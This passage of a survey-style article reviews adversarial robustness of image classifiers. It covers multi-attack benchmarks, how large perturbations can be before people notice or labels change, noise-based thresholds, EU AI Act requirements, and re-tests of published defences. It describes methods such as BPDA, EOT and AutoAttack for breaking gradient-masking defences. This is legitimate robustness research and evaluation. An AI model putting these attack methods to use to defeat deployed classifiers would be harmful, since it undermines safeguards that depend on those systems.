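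Averaging these ratios gives a different score from dividing total accuracies. If the references keep 80% accuracy at a small size and 10% at a large one, and a network keeps 40% and 10%, its UAR is 100 × 50/90, or about 56. Its average competitiveness ratio is 75, because the large size counts as much as the small one. Equal weighting prevents easy sizes from dominating the score, but a few points of accuracy at a hard size can change it a lot.

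The best average score was 67.76, from a network trained on ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ perturbations with additional data. The highest score any network got on its worst attack was 3.30. Reference accuracy cannot exceed 100%, so every network had an attack that left it with at most 3.3% accuracy, below the 10% expected from guessing. Elastic warping was one of the main weaknesses, and no network averaged more than 38.48 against it. None of the 16 networks had trained on all nine attack types, while each reference had trained on the attack being tested. The attack sizes also go well beyond the usual budgets, up to 25.5/255 in ℓ∞ and 2.5 in ℓ2. The worst-case scores therefore show that current training doesn't carry over to every attack, but not that these networks fail at small sizes.

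Another of the benchmark's measures, the stability constant, tests matching by damage by checking whether attacks that damage the references almost equally also do so to another network. It compares an attack from the network's own training (or no attack) with any other attack that causes almost the same error in the references. For each pair, it divides the difference in the network's accuracy by the difference in the references' error, and the constant is the largest result. For the network with the best worst-case score, the constant is 4,947. The references' errors are averages of three runs on 10,000 test images, so two unequal errors differ by at least 1/30,000. The network's accuracy must therefore have differed by at least 16 percentage points between two attacks that damaged the references almost equally.

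### Training against several kinds at once

Tramèr and Boneh had given a reason to expect such failures by proving that no classifier can resist both ℓ∞ and ℓ1 changes in a simple artificial task. Each input in the task has one strong feature, usually +1 for one class and −1 for the other, and many weak features that lean slightly towards the right class. Suppose there are 3,072 weak features, each with an average of +0.054 or −0.054, depending on the class, and a standard deviation of 1. Their sum is around +166 or −166, with a standard deviation of 55, so its sign nearly always identifies the class.

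An ℓ∞ attacker who can move every feature by 0.108 reverses the sum of the weak features but can hardly affect the strong feature, so a classifier needs the strong feature to resist this attack. An ℓ1 attacker with a total budget of 2 reverses the strong feature but can hardly affect the sum, so here the classifier needs the weak features. By the theorem, no way of combining the features gets the average error over the two attacks below 50%, which is no better than guessing. Tramèr and Boneh proved a similar, slightly weaker result for ℓ∞ changes and small rotations and shifts.

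Results on real images are less extreme. Tramèr and Boneh trained CIFAR-10 networks against two attacks at a time, using whichever did more harm to each training image. They allowed changes of up to 4/255 in ℓ∞, up to 2000/255 in ℓ1, and shifts of up to 3 pixels with rotations of up to 30°. The table shows accuracy when the attacker can choose either attack for each image.

| Training | ℓ∞ or ℓ1 | ℓ∞ or rotation and shift |
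|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ only | 16.4% | 8.7% |
| The other kind only | 53.1% | 0.0% |
| Both | 61.1% | 65.7% |
| Best possible without a trade-off | 66.2% | 71.0% |

The last row gives the lower of the accuracies that two specialised networks reach, each against its own attack. A network trained on both kinds of attack came within about 5 percentage points of that figure. On MNIST, with ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ perturbations together, accuracy was only about 50%, partly because the network had again learned to mask its gradients.

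An attacker can also combine two kinds of change in one image, which requires a rule for combining their budgets. Tramèr and Boneh let the attacker split a single allowance, for example using half the rotation and shift with half the ℓ∞ change. This lowered the accuracy of the CIFAR-10 network trained on both from 65.7% to 56.0%. For ℓ∞ and ℓ1, accuracy fell only from 61.1% to 58.0%. *A Closer Look at Robustness to L-infinity and Spatial Perturbations* (2022) objects that splitting the allowance limits the attacker unreasonably, and allows the full amount of both. Both rules are coherent, but the second describes a stronger attacker.

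Later methods have improved on these results. Kaufmann and colleagues report that training on ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ with learned noise raised UA2 on CIFAR-10 to 51.1%, from 21.4% for the best network trained on a single norm. They also report 45.8% for ordinary ℓ2 training on CIFAR-10, so the gain may be closer to 5 points than 30. Training within an LPIPS budget raised UA2 on 100 ImageNet classes from 22.6% to 26.2%, and a penalty that keeps the network's internal features stable raised it to 29.5%. Dai and colleagues found that a million synthetic training images improved the average competitiveness ratio but left the worst case about the same.

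The most recent figure comes from *AUTO-ART* (Talluri, 2026), an independent researcher's preprint about a testing tool. It reports a 23.5-point gap between average and worst-case robustness for leading CIFAR-10 networks across several kinds of perturbation. The direction agrees with MultiRobustBench, but the size needs independent confirmation. The preprint presents the gap as its own measurement in one place, and in another describes the 2023 benchmark as showing a gap of "more than 23 points". Talluri reports that Dai and colleagues turned in 2025 to continual training, which adds new attacks to a network's training as they appear and tries to preserve its resistance to old ones.

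### What a matched budget allows

Suppose a network keeps 55% accuracy at 8/255 in ℓ∞, 70% at 0.5 in ℓ2 and 30% against snow, and that good reference networks keep 60%, 75% and 65%. The network achieves 92% of the reference accuracy in ℓ∞ and 93% in ℓ2, so it is about equally good at both, even though its raw accuracy is much higher in ℓ2. Against snow it achieves only 46% of the reference accuracy, which is a real weakness. A second network's results at the same sizes could be compared directly with the first's, attack by attack.

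These ratios show where better training could help, but they don't show that snow is a greater danger than an ℓ∞ change, because the references measure how hard an attack is to resist, not how easily someone could carry it out. For example, an attacker who uploads a file can alter every pixel slightly, but one who puts a sticker on a road sign can alter only a patch.

A single score over all kinds of change hides this difference and depends on which attacks are included. MultiRobustBench's average gives JPEG attacks two ninths of the weight and colour one ninth only because it includes two JPEG attacks and one colour attack. Those weights would suit an attacker who used all nine types equally often. For any other attacker, the separate results are more useful than the average.

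## Linking perturbation size to human judgement and conditions of use

Matching the budgets of two attacks makes them comparable, but it doesn't justify the size of either budget. Most researchers use 8/255 on CIFAR-10 because earlier researchers did. A perturbation size is critical, and not just customary, if something important changes at that size. People might begin to notice the alteration, the correct label might change, or the classifier might begin to fail under the conditions in which people use it. These changes happen at very different sizes.

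### Whether people notice the change

Many papers justify a small ε by claiming that people can't see the change. *On the Suitability of Lp-Norms for Creating and Preventing Adversarial Examples* (Sharif, Bauer and Reiter, 2018) shows that a small distance under a norm doesn't guarantee this. In online studies with MNIST and CIFAR-10 images, participants often put an original and its altered version in different classes, although the distance between them was within limits that published papers used. Earlier work had shown that two images can also look alike when a norm puts them far apart, as with the shifted stripes in the previous section.

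Redgrave and Czajka (2025), in *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy*, measured how visible perturbations of several sizes are to people. They showed 330 online participants 50 bird images each, at 224 by 224 pixels. These were ten photographs in five versions, the original and copies attacked at 1, 2, 4 and 8/255 in ℓ∞. Participants judged whether each image had been altered. They mostly missed the smallest changes but spotted more than half of the altered images at 4/255 and over 80% at 8/255.

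Redgrave and Czajka conclude that robustness to small perturbations matters more than robustness to larger ones, since a human operator could catch the larger ones. Giving more weight to small perturbations would change which training method looks best. Redgrave and Czajka compared ordinary PGD training with a method that does not perturb the pixels most important to another trained network during training. The table gives the accuracy of a ResNet-50 on the bird photographs under AutoAttack.

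| Training | Clean | 1/255 | 2/255 | 4/255 | 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 34.63% | 27.79% | 22.19% | 13.37% | 4.59% |
| Important pixels left alone | 57.21% | 43.97% | 31.68% | 13.67% | 1.64% |

The second method is 16 points better at 1/255 and 3 points worse at 8/255. The curves cross just above 4/255, roughly where most participants began to notice the attack.

Participants in another study were much worse at spotting perturbations of the same size. *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting* (2026) describes an attack on large vision-language models, which answer questions about images. Participants saw 25 attacked and 25 clean images in random order. They identified 42% of the attacked images at ε = 16 on the 0–255 scale and 27.4% at ε = 8.

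The images and attacks differed, but so did the tests. Redgrave and Czajka's participants could compare five versions of one photograph, and had seen an example at 8/255 before they started. Four fifths of their images were also altered, which may have encouraged them to answer "altered" when in doubt. Somebody who gives that answer every time detects 100% of attacks without seeing any of them, so a detection rate means little without the rate of false alarms on clean images. Psychologists often combine the two in a sensitivity score,

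$$d'=z(\text{detection rate})-z(\text{false-alarm rate}),$$

where $z$ converts a percentage into standard deviations on a normal curve. Detecting 80% of attacks gives a $d'$ of about 1.7 if the person also flags 20% of clean images, but only 0.6 if the person flags 60% of them. A visibility threshold could then be the ε at which $d'$ reaches a chosen value.

Visibility also varies between attacks of the same size. In a second test from the vision-language paper, ten participants saw 40 images, ten from each of four attacks at ε = 16, and picked the 20 that looked most altered. They picked 84% of the images from one attack, 54% from another and about 30% from each of the other two. Because everyone had to pick exactly half the images, the four rates must average 50%, so they rank the attacks but don't measure how visible each one is. Still, the gap between 84% and 30% is large for the same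 ε.

Automatic measures cost less than studies with human participants, but they don't measure visibility directly. *RAID* (2025), a dataset for testing detectors of AI-generated images, reports the LPIPS distance and SSIM, an index of structural similarity that equals 1 for identical images. At a perturbation size of 8/255, LPIPS averaged 0.09 and SSIM 0.85. At 32/255, they averaged 0.40 and 0.47. The paper does not call any of these changes imperceptible, since a lower distance doesn't prove that people can't see the change.

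A comparison in *Vision-Language Model Confidence Is Not a Property of the Answer* (2026) supports this caution. The paper's attack at 8/255 had a mean LPIPS of 0.067, compared with 0.074 for cropping two pixels and resizing the image, and 0.006 for saving it again as a high-quality JPEG. The attack was slightly smaller than a trivial crop by LPIPS, yet a viewer could see it on close inspection in a minority of images.

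Another way to set a budget is to ask the people who would have to notice the perturbation. For *Analyzing Physical Adversarial Example Threats to Machine Learning in Election Systems* (2026), six US election security experts reviewed physical adversarial examples and voted on which levels of noise they could not perceive. The chosen budgets were 16/255 in ℓ∞, 2 in ℓ2 and 20 in ℓ1. The ℓ∞ value is four times the size at which most of Redgrave and Czajka's participants noticed a change. The panel was small, but its members judged the kind of object they would have to check. Their votes also match budgets across norms by visibility, without a conversion formula or reference models.

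### When the correct label changes

A visible change to an image can leave its correct label unchanged. A 7 covered in grey speckles is still a 7, and a classifier should classify it as one. But measuring robust accuracy means assuming that the original label stays correct for every allowed change, and this assumption fails once ε is large enough.

Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, turned this failure into an attack. Their invariance attack reverses the usual aim by changing what people see in an image while leaving the model's answer the same. For example, altering a few strokes might make people read a 7 as a 3 while the model still answers "7". Standard scoring counts this as a success for the model because its answer hasn't changed. Tramèr and colleagues found such changes within budgets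 at which some of the models were provably robust. The proofs were correct, since the models' answers stayed constant throughout the budget, but people no longer agreed with those answers. Training a model to keep its answer constant under larger changes made the problem worse.

Distances between real images also put a ceiling on ε. In *Defense Against the Dark Arts* (Goodfellow, 2018), an overview of research on adversarial examples, Ian Goodfellow looked for MNIST digits that are close together but belong to different classes. One pair, a 7 and a 9, had an ℓ2 distance of only 3.21. The image halfway between them is about 1.6 from each, and a classifier can give it only one label. At least one of the two digits must therefore have a critical ε of at most 1.6, however good the classifier is. For any two images $x$ and $x'$ with different correct labels,

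$$\min\{\varepsilon^*(x),\varepsilon^*(x')\}\le\tfrac{1}{2}\|x-x'\|.$$

The same pair shows why ℓ2 is a poor guide to the correct label. Changing all 784 pixels of a digit by 0.25 produces a perturbation with an ℓ2 size of 7, although people can still read the digit easily. An ℓ2 budget large enough to include this harmless change also allows an attacker to turn the 7 into the 9. ℓ∞ ranks the two changes correctly, because the harmless one has a size of 0.25 and the change to the 9 has a size of 0.996. Goodfellow makes the same point about uniform noise and adds that ℓ0 and ℓ1 also fail on such noise, though they can do better in other cases.

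The ceiling is different for every image. Let $c_i$ be the smallest change that alters the correct label of image $i$. Suppose five images have $c_i$ values of 2, 9, 15, 20 and 40, in units of 1/255, and ε is 8/255. A classifier that always gives the correct label must change its answer for some perturbation of the first image within this budget. Standard scoring marks this as an error, so the classifier's robust accuracy is 80%. To score 100%, a classifier would have to mislabel some perturbed version of the first image. Muthukumar and colleagues conclude from this kind of conflict that perfect robust accuracy under a norm may be neither achievable nor desirable.

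In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) compared classifiers with people on CIFAR-10 images attacked at 8/255. Their best network reached 74% accuracy under AutoAttack, and they predicted from trends in model and dataset size that accuracy would level off near 90%. They then ran a small human evaluation on attacked images that had fooled this network. They estimated that people would also reach only about 90%, because some of the images no longer showed the original class.

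On this estimate, the network was about 16 points short of a sensible target, compared with 26 points short of 100%. But the human figure isn't a robust accuracy in the sense used for models, because the attack targeted a network and nobody searched for the changes that would most confuse a person. People's true worst-case accuracy could be below 90%.

Some images have a ceiling close to zero because they are ambiguous before anyone alters them. In *False Positives in Robustness Checking of Neural Networks*, Afzal, Gupta and colleagues (2025) studied adversarial examples that the verifier α,β-CROWN finds. In one case, a network's classification changed from 0 to 6 on a digit that already resembled both. They call such a case a false positive because the new classification is defensible.

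They checked the verifier's findings by hand for one MNIST network and one CIFAR-10 network, both at ε = 0.03. On MNIST, 79 of 695 adversarial examples (11.4%) were false positives, though the paper also gives a rate of 12.86%, which does not match its counts. On CIFAR-10, 35 of 615 (5.7%) were false positives.

These percentages overstate the effect on robust accuracy. Afzal and colleagues reran the verifier, set to ignore any answer that at least three of nine other classifiers had given for the original digit. The number of MNIST images that it proved robust rose only from 294 to 307 out of 993. For most of the ambiguous digits, the verifier found another error nearby that was indefensible. At ε = 0.03, changes in the correct label therefore explain very few of this network's failures. They should explain more at larger perturbation sizes and for more robust networks, whose indefensible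 errors are further away.

### Why large noise misses small weaknesses

Many classifiers are never attacked and only have to handle errors from poor cameras and bad transmission. Under these conditions, a random perturbation seems a more natural test than a worst-case one, and the two tests give very different thresholds.

Sutton, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *How Adversarial Attacks Can Disrupt Seemingly Stable Accurate Classifiers*, compared adversarial changes with random noise image by image. They trained networks to distinguish two classes at a time, such as aeroplanes and cats, and used a gradient attack to search for a small change that would make the network misclassify each image. For every image where the attack succeeded, they then made 2,000 copies with different random noise, whose ℓ2 size was up to 2, 5 or 10 times that of the attack. They also tested a pretrained ImageNet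 network with noise up to 10 times the size of the attack. The table counts an image as broken by noise if the network misclassified at least one of its 2,000 noisy copies.

| Test images | Broken by the attack | Of these, broken by noise at 2× | At 5× | At 10× |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 89.96% | 0.17% | 2.57% | 40.57% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 53.01% | 0.09% | 13.35% | 57.43% |
| Traffic signs (GTSRB) | 77.00% | 0.36% | 5.1% | 36.07% |
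| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 94.2% | not tested | not tested | 2.5% |

An attack moves the image directly towards the nearest error. Random noise spreads over all $n$ dimensions, so only about $1/\sqrt{n}$ of its length lies in that direction. For a CIFAR-10 image, this fraction is about 1/55, so noise must be about 55 times as large as the attack to move the image equally far towards the error.

Sutton and colleagues prove a precise version for a flat decision boundary. If the boundary is at distance $\varepsilon$ and the noise comes from a ball of radius $s$, the chance that one draw crosses the boundary is at most

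$$\frac{1}{2}\Big(1-\frac{\varepsilon^2}{s^2}\Big)^{n/2}.$$

For a CIFAR-10 image and $s=10\varepsilon$, this is about one in ten million. In 2,000 draws, noise should cause errors on at most about one image in 5,000, but it did so on 40.57% of them. The theorem explains why attacks are so much more efficient than noise, but greatly understates how often noise succeeded. Curved decision boundaries may be one cause. Another is that an attack gives only an upper bound on the distance to the nearest error. If the nearest error were a third closer than the one the attack found, the formula would allow about one success in 2,000 draws.

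In practice, a classifier can pass thousands of tests with noise far larger than its critical ε. In CIFAR-10 experiments by Sutton and colleagues, adding noise during training left the networks about as vulnerable to attack as before and greatly reduced their accuracy.

### Thresholds that allow a few failures

Critical ε does not tolerate a single harmful change, however improbable. Someone worried about sensor noise may prefer a threshold that does. Huang, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *ε-weakened Robustness of Deep Neural Networks*, define one. They use ε for the share of failures and $r$ for the perturbation size, but to keep ε for size, the share is written here as $q$. The failure-tolerant threshold of an image is the largest size at which less than a share $q$ of all allowed changes cause an error:

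$$\varepsilon_q(x)=\sup\Big\{\varepsilon:\Pr_{\delta}\big[f(x+\delta)\ne y\big]<q\Big\},$$

where $\delta$ is a random change drawn evenly from everything within the budget.

The right $q$ depends on the application. If a camera takes 30 pictures a second and failures are independent, a $q$ of 1% means an error about every three seconds, and 0.1% means one about every 33 seconds.

Huang and colleagues find $\varepsilon_q$ by binary search over perturbation sizes. At each size, they classify many randomly perturbed copies of the image and decide whether the share of errors is below $q$. This takes only forward passes, so it works on networks far too large for a verifier. On a ResNet-18 for CIFAR-10, more than 90% of test images met the 1% standard at an ℓ∞ size of 12.75/255, and the average threshold at that standard was 59/255. Huang and colleagues note that attacks on popular CIFAR-10 networks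 almost always succeed at 8/255.

The standard deviation of a yes-or-no result with probability $p$ is $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, but their formula mistakenly leaves out the square root. With $q$ at 1%, this makes the safety margin about a tenth of what it should be. An image whose true failure rate is exactly 1% would pass roughly 38% of the time, instead of the intended 0.1%. Images far from the limit are hardly affected, so the thresholds are probably only slightly too high. It is harder to explain why the average threshold for a DenseNet-121 fell from 64.31 to 61.75 when $q$ rose from 15% to 20%, since allowing more failures can never lower a threshold.

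Under this definition, a classifier can also count as "robust" around an image it misclassifies, because the image is a single point and makes up none of the volume around it. For the network RegNetX, Huang and colleagues found that 4.18% of misclassified test images got the correct label in more than 99% of their noisy copies.

A more practical limitation is the choice of noise. Huang and colleagues motivate their threshold with raindrops on a lens and changes in light, but rain does not alter each pixel independently. A threshold for rain would need a model of how rain randomly alters images. Even with a good model, the threshold would not protect against an attacker who searches for the remaining 1% of perturbations.

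### Between noise and attack

A threshold based on noise and one based on attacks are the two ends of a scale. Rossolini (2026), in *How Worst-Case Are Adversarial Attacks?*, fills in the middle to find out whether an attack's success is evidence of weakness to noise. He starts with the direction $v$ of a successful attack and draws random perturbations that lean towards it:

$$R(x;v,\kappa,r)=\Pr_{\xi\sim\mathcal{N}(\kappa v,\,I)}\big[f(x+\Pi_r(\xi))\ne y\big].$$

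Here $\xi$ is random noise with an added component of strength κ along $v$, and $\Pi_r$ rescales the result to the size $r$ of the original attack. With κ = 0 the perturbation is pure noise, and as κ grows it approaches the attack.

Under the ℓ2 norm, the share of a perturbation's length that points along $v$ is about $\kappa/\sqrt{\kappa^2+D}$, where $D$ is the number of pixel values. For a 224-by-224 photograph, this share is typically about 0.3% for pure noise. It rises to 5% at a κ of 20 and 39% at a κ of 165. Rossolini uses $D^{1/4}$, or roughly 20 for ImageNet, as a reference value at which perturbations still behave much like noise.

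He attacked 2,000 ImageNet photographs and sampled 256 perturbations around each attack. The table gives results for a ResNet-50 at 8/255 in ℓ∞. DN, his own attack, averages gradients over noisy directions to find errors that lie in larger regions.

| Attack | Attack success rate | Failure rate at the reference κ | κ needed for a 25% failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| DN | 99.5% | 17.8% | 26 |
| Fast gradient sign method | 90.9% | 14.4% | 33 |
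| PGD, 5 steps | 100% | 3.6% | 135 |
| PGD, 20 steps | 100% | 3.1% | 165 |

PGD succeeds on every image, but the errors it finds are very isolated and disappear when the direction of the perturbation changes a little. The fast gradient sign method succeeds on fewer images, but its errors are surrounded by many others. A high success rate for PGD is therefore weak evidence that a classifier will fail under noise of the same size. Rossolini also tested pure noise, with up to 700,000 draws per image, and it caused far fewer errors than the attacks except at large ε.

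This does not make PGD a poor attack, because an attacker needs only one error, however isolated. Nobody should expect a rate of 17.8% from a noisy camera, because the perturbations are still biased towards a direction that an attack found. The reference value is a rule of thumb. DN's first place at low κ is unsurprising because Rossolini designed it to do well there.

One of his findings could help set thresholds for individual images. At low κ, the images at risk were mostly those the network was unsure about even before any change. Confidence may identify the images that ordinary noise could affect, although it is known to be unreliable under attack.

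### Measuring direction as well as size

Rossolini's κ describes how close an attack is to noise. The Projected Displacement measure of Muthukumar and colleagues, introduced in the previous section, describes how close a change is to altering the correct label. With $\tilde{x}$ standing for a training image of another class, the threat of a change $\delta$ to an image $x$ is, in simplified form,

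$$d(x,\delta)=\max_{\tilde{x}}\;\delta\cdot\frac{\tilde{x}-x}{\|\tilde{x}-x\|_2}.$$

For Goodfellow's 7, a change of ℓ2 size 1.6 directly towards the 9 has a threat of 1.6. Random speckles that move every pixel by 0.25 have an ℓ2 size of 7, but their component along any one direction is typically only about 1/28 of that, or 0.25. The maximum over thousands of training images would be higher, perhaps around 1. The measure still rates the speckles as less of a threat than the change towards the 9, although their ℓ2 size is more than four times as large.

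In this form, the threat of a change never exceeds its ℓ2 size. A threat limit of 1 therefore allows every change with an ℓ2 size up to 1, including the tiny harmful ones that noise tests miss. It also allows many larger changes that do not change the label. This measure fits the second meaning of "critical" much better than a norm does. The set of allowed changes is also convex, so an attack can project onto it efficiently, and Muthukumar and colleagues adapted AutoAttack to do so.

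The measure can also account for how serious different errors are. Users can give less weight to directions that lead to a related class, so that mistaking one breed of dog for another counts as a smaller threat than mistaking a dog for a truck. They can also mark the part of the image that matters. These choices tie the threshold to a task, but they make results harder to compare between laboratories, since two laboratories with different class hierarchies would use different budgets.

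### Attackers who don't need to hide

All the thresholds so far assume that the altered image stays close to a particular original. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) object in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* that real attackers rarely face this restriction. Someone who wants a self-driving car to miss a stop sign can knock the sign over. Someone uploading a forbidden picture needs viewers to recognise its content, but they have never seen the original and won't mind a border, a crop or heavy noise. The size at which a change becomes visible is irrelevant to such attackers, and a classifier that withstands perturbations of 8/255 may be no safer against them than one that doesn't.

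This is a strong objection to treating robust accuracy at a small ε as a measure of security, but a much weaker one to using it as a controlled test. Goodfellow describes the purpose of a norm as propagating labels. Testing a classifier on new images requires knowing their correct labels, and a small budget around a labelled image supplies these without further human labelling, so any failure the test finds is a real error. Other researchers can also repeat the test with the same set of allowed changes, which would be difficult with a rule like "any picture that viewers still recognise".

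The reply works only if ε is small enough for the labels to remain correct, which is a reason to keep ε well below the ceiling set by the most ambiguous images. A classifier that fails at a small ε would also fail against an attacker with more freedom, but passing provides no evidence about changes outside the budget.

### What European law requires

A legal limit could make a particular ε critical regardless of how people see images. The most relevant rule, Article 15 of the European Union's AI Act, requires high-risk AI systems to achieve an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and lists adversarial examples among the threats that suppliers must address where appropriate. It does not specify a perturbation norm, an ε or a minimum robust accuracy. Suppliers must declare their systems' accuracy in the instructions for use, and the European Commission is to encourage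 the development of benchmarks and measurement methods.

These duties do not apply yet. According to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (The National Law Review, 2026), an amending law that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed the rules for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the system. Article 15 leaves the supplier of an image classifier to justify a perturbation size from the system's intended use. A supplier who only cites 8/255 would be relying on a research convention that does not appear in the Article.

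## Published defences tested again with stronger attacks

A supplier who can justify a value of ε still has to show that the attack behind the reported accuracy was strong enough. Researchers have checked this for dozens of published defences by retesting them with the same model, norm and ε, changing only the attack. A fall in accuracy then shows how much the original test overestimated robustness. Changing the other conditions would spoil the comparison. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues note in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) that an ℓ∞ attack on a defence designed for ℓ2 changes can be useful research but does not refute the original claim.

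### Gradient masking in one defence

A model masks its gradients if gradient-based attacks fail on it even though adversarial examples exist. Many defences do this by accident, but k-Winners-Take-All (k-WTA) was designed to do it. It keeps only the $k$ largest outputs of each layer and sets the rest to 0. Suppose a layer's outputs are 1.00, 0.99 and 0.20, and $k$ is 1. The next layer receives 1.00, 0 and 0. If a tiny change to the image raises the second output to 1.01, the next layer receives 0, 1.01 and 0 instead. These switches make the loss jump, and it hardly changes between jumps.

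The staircase function $L(z)=\lfloor 10z\rfloor/10$ has the same problem. It rises by 1 for every unit of $z$, but its gradient is 0 everywhere except at the jumps, so an attack that follows the gradient never moves. Comparing two points further apart reveals the slope. The function is 0.2 at $z=0.25$ and 0.8 at $z=0.85$, which gives a slope of $0.6/0.6=1$.

The paper that introduced k-WTA reported that an adversarially trained network kept 50.0% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under transfer attacks and gradient attacks with 20 to 40 steps and no restarts. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) tested the network again at 8/255 in ℓ∞ in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*. When they ran PGD for 400 steps, the loss fluctuated wildly and errors appeared seemingly by chance. A plot of the loss near one image showed plateaus and jumps even for changes of less than 0.1%. They therefore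 estimated the slope of the loss over a wider area, using 20,000 random perturbations at every step, and this attack reduced accuracy to 0.16% after 100 steps.

That attack evaluates about 2 million perturbed copies of each image. AttackBench's limit of 2,000 passes would not have been enough for a single step. Such a limit makes sense for comparing attacks, but it can make a defence look robust when attacking it only takes a lot of computation. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, had already argued that a model that takes ten seconds to attack is no more robust than one that takes one second.

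Gradient masking also made adversarial training ineffective for the k-WTA network. The same architecture keeps over 40% accuracy under attack when it is adversarially trained without k-WTA. The attack used during training probably failed on k-WTA, as the attacks in the original tests did, so the network was not trained on the examples it needed.

### Nine defences from one conference

Athalye and colleagues examined all nine defences presented at the 2018 ICLR machine learning conference that claimed white-box robustness without a proof. Seven relied on masked gradients, and new attacks broke six of these completely and one partially. The table lists four of the nine, all with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.031, or about 8/255.

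| Defence | Dataset | Reported accuracy | Accuracy in the re-test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding | CIFAR-10 | 50% | 0% |
| Random resizing and padding | ImageNet | 32.8% | 0% |
| PixelDefend | CIFAR-10 | 46% | 9% |
| Mądry and colleagues' adversarial training | CIFAR-10 | about 47% | 47% |

Thermometer encoding turns each pixel value into a row of ones and zeros. With ten levels, 0.66 and 0.69 both become 1111110000. Because a change this small doesn't alter the encoding, the gradient is 0. Athalye and colleagues ran the encoding normally on the forward pass but replaced it with a smooth ramp on the backward pass, a method they called Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation (BPDA). The resulting gradients are slightly wrong, but following them over many steps still leads to a misclassification.

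The developers had also combined the encoding with adversarial training and reported 80% accuracy under attack. Accuracy fell to 30% in the re-test, well below that of adversarial training alone. The original results had already suggested that the 80% figure was too high, because examples transferred from another network cut accuracy to 67%, and an attacker with full access should have done at least as well.

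Random resizing and padding changes the image differently each time, so a gradient computed for one draw may be useless for the next. Averaging the gradient over a sample of draws at each step, a technique called Expectation over Transformation (EOT), reduced accuracy to 0%. The developers had dismissed an attack over all the possible draws as "computationally impossible", but EOT doesn't need to try them all.

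PixelDefend is a purifying defence that uses a generative model to replace each image with a more probable one nearby before classification. Its developers had dismissed attacks on the whole system because gradients tend to vanish through the purifier's long computation. The re-test used BPDA, which approximates those gradients instead of computing them through the purifier.

### AutoAttack's four parts

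BPDA and EOT require someone to study each defence and work out where its gradients fail. Croce and Hein wanted a test that anyone could run without choosing any settings. AutoAttack applies four attacks that tend to fail on different networks:

1. **APGD with cross-entropy loss** corrects badly chosen step sizes. It starts with steps of 2ε and, in a 100-step run, reviews its progress after steps 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99. If fewer than 75% of the steps since the last review raised the loss, it halves the step size and returns to the best point so far. It also does this if the best loss has stalled and the last review left the step size alone.
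2. **Targeted APGD with the difference of logits ratio (DLR)** catches networks on which cross-entropy stops giving a gradient. It makes 100 steps towards each of the nine most likely wrong classes.
3. **Targeted FAB**, a minimum-norm attack, aims at each of those nine classes. It works from the gradients of the class scores and can succeed on some networks with masked gradients.
4. **Square Attack** makes 5,000 queries and catches networks with misleading gradients.

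Each attack runs only on images that withstood all the earlier ones. An image that withstands every attack goes through at least 7,000 passes, including 200 and 1,800 from the two APGD attacks but not counting FAB's.

The second attack deals with a simple form of masking. If a network's scores for three classes are 1,000, 700 and 200, its probability for the first class rounds to exactly 1, and the cross-entropy gradient rounds to 0. DLR divides the lead of the correct class $y$ by the gap between the largest and third-largest scores:

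$$\mathrm{DLR}=-\frac{z_y-\max_{i\ne y}z_i}{z_{\pi_1}-z_{\pi_3}}.$$

Here it equals −300/800, or −0.375, and scores of 10, 7 and 2 would give the same value. The targeted version replaces the highest-scoring incorrect class with the chosen class and adjusts the denominator slightly.

The next table gives the accuracy of four CIFAR-10 networks under each attack when it ran alone on all the test images. Atzmon and colleagues developed one of the networks, and Wang and Zhang developed another.

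| Network | Reported | APGD, cross-entropy | Targeted APGD | FAB | Square | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mądry and colleagues | 47.04% | 44.75% | 44.28% | 44.75% | 53.10% | 44.04% |
| Atzmon and colleagues | 43.17% | 79.67% | 41.16% | 40.73% | 47.99% | 40.22% |
| Wang and Zhang | 66.9% | 69.62% | 29.73% | 29.10% | 66.77% | 26.93% |
| k-WTA | 52.4% | 39.99% | 32.34% | 79.28% | 20.44% | 18.50% |

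Cross-entropy fails badly on the second network because the network's scores are very large. On k-WTA, FAB leaves accuracy at its clean value of 79.28%, while Square Attack lowers it more than any of the gradient attacks.

Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 deterministic models from recent conference papers. Accuracy was more than 10 points below the reported figure for 13 models, and more than 30 points below it for eight of those, but the median drop was only about 4 points. AutoAttack gave a higher accuracy than reported for only one model, by 0.03 points. The original evaluation of that model had used PGD with 180 restarts of 200 steps each.

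### What a fixed suite can miss

AutoAttack has no settings to choose, so two laboratories that test the same network should get nearly the same score. The RobustBench leaderboard uses it for this reason. According to *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022), the leaderboard by then covered more than 120 models and listed both the AutoAttack accuracy and the best-known accuracy for each. The best-known accuracy is needed because a stronger attack may find errors that AutoAttack missed. For example, k-WTA kept 18.50% accuracy under AutoAttack but almost none under the tailored attack by Tramèr and colleagues.

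Developers can also overfit to a fixed suite of attacks without cheating. For example, a developer might try ten designs that all have a true robust accuracy of 40%, which AutoAttack overestimates by 0 to 10 points. If the developer publishes the design with the best score, it will be the one on which AutoAttack works worst. Croce and Hein themselves recommend AutoAttack as a minimum test for new defences.

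New attacks have continued to find weaknesses that earlier ones missed. Talluri cites work on "imbalanced gradients", where one term of the loss dominates another and steers the attack in a poor direction. An attack that separates the terms outperformed AutoAttack on 16 of 20 defended models.

### Adaptive attacks on thirteen defences

An adaptive attack is designed for the defence under test, using knowledge of how that defence works. Carlini and colleagues consider such attacks the most important part of any evaluation, since a real attacker would also study the defence. They let the defender keep some information secret, such as new random numbers drawn for each image, but not the method.

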